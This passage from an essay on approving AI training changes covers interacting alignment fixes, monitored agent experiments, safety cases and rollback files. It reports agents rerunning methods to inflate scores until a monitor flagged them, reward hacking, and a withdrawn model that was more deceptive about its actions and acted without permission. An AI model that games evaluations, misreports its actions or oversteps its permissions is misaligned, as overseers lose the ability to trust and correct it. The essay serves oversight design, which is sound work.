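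Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that significantly reduced scores on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Yet all ten winning fixes lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the fix for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. None of the instruction-following drops was statistically significant on its own, because the tests were so small that a fix failed only if it lost roughly 11 to 13 points. It is less likely that all ten declines were due to chance, although the comparisons shared prompts and some shared a starting model. If the losses add up, a developer who applied several of these fixes to one model could seriously damage its capabilities even though each fix passed review.

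In these main experiments, the rejection rule covered capabilities but not the other nine alignment failures. Chen and colleagues recognise that correcting one failure can worsen another, so in a further experiment they had agents correct all ten together. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, increased the model's awareness of being tested or made it refuse more harmless requests. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours contained only about 2,400 examples. The checkpoint trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

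This joint test is a much better model for approval than ten separate tests, because it measures how the whole dataset affects every disposition in the list. But the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and evidence on the order of training stages suggests they might not.

Each winning method's score is biased upwards because the method was selected as the best of roughly 150, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A monitor flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had exploited this variation by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three, but no cheating method became a reported result. A fresh run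 of the winning method with a new seed removes most of the upward bias.

### What a person can still check

Suppose a team of agents proposes ten acceptable changes a week. Those changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and the next week's changes will interact with them too. An approver can't read enough training data or order enough ablations to keep up.

The approver can test a batch of changes together by comparing the new model, trained with all of them, with the old one. If the new model passes, the approver doesn't need to know what each change contributed. If it fails, the developer can train two models, each with half of the changes. When only one half fails, the developer splits that half again, so finding one flawed change among eight takes three rounds. When neither half fails, the problem requires changes from both halves, either because they interact or because their effects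 add up past the limit. The developer can then release one half and hold back the other.

If only one of the 45 pairs is bad, testing 15 at random has only a one-in-three chance of including it. It makes more sense to start with changes that have a reason to interact, such as two that affect how the model responds to disagreement, or one that produces the training text for another.

People can also check whether the description of a change is accurate. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit required a new review. The monitors were Claude models, so anyone relying on them should inspect some approved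 methods as well as the rejected ones.

If the testing budget still can't cover every proposed change, the remaining option is to accept fewer changes per release, since even a proposal that takes almost no effort to write can require a lot of testing before approval.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case gives an approver a single argument to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases.

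OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of older industries.

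The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists many of the measures in OpenAI's proposed guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning. Agents and people would review training datasets, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, and would set thresholds that block further progress. They would store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, and a live monitor would pause a run before it caused harm. None of these measures tests how the parts of a recipe combine, although reviewing data and graders would catch some flawed components.

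By 18 November, safety cases had partly moved from proposal to practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced them and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to public release. These steps are much broader than training stages such as SFT and DPO, so a disposition that appears after one training stage and changes in the next could pass through the whole research phase without a formal review between the two stages.

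A safety case for a recipe would need an explicit claim about interactions, not just the claim that every component passed. A stronger claim would be that the exact combination passed a stated set of tests, that specific ablations found no large interactions, and that monitoring can catch specific remaining risks. Critics could then challenge each of these claims.

### What an approval file would need

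The approver also needs the records that support the argument. Published recipes or company procedures already include some of these records, but the complete file is a proposal.

| Item | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Open recipes such as Olmo 3 name the models that wrote some of their data | Record the checkpoint, system prompt and reward behind every generated example |
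| Tested doses | Recipe reports give data shares and learning rates | Test the highest and lowest doses that the approval allows |
| Checkpoint results | Open recipes report benchmark scores after each stage | Test dispositions at every handover, in several contexts |
| Untested combinations | Some reports compare a few combinations | List the important gaps and the reason for accepting each one |
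| Rollback conditions | Companies withdraw or hold back models that perform badly | Fix the thresholds, the person responsible and the version to restore before training starts |

The list of untested combinations is the least familiar item and probably the most useful. For a recipe with eight changes, the list might show that the developer tested the full recipe and eight ablations, that three pairs of changes share a reward signal, and that nobody trained any of those pairs without the other changes. An approver could then ask for one more run or knowingly accept the gap. The file should also include the range of starting checkpoints and doses that the approval covers, so that the approver reopens the decision if the SFT data later changes.

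Rollback conditions need to specify how far back to go. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to run new reinforcement learning from the same base model, which would discard the flawed post-training instead of correcting it with another stage. That works only if the new run doesn't reuse the old model's outputs, so a rollback plan also has to cover the withdrawn model's rollouts and any model already training on them.
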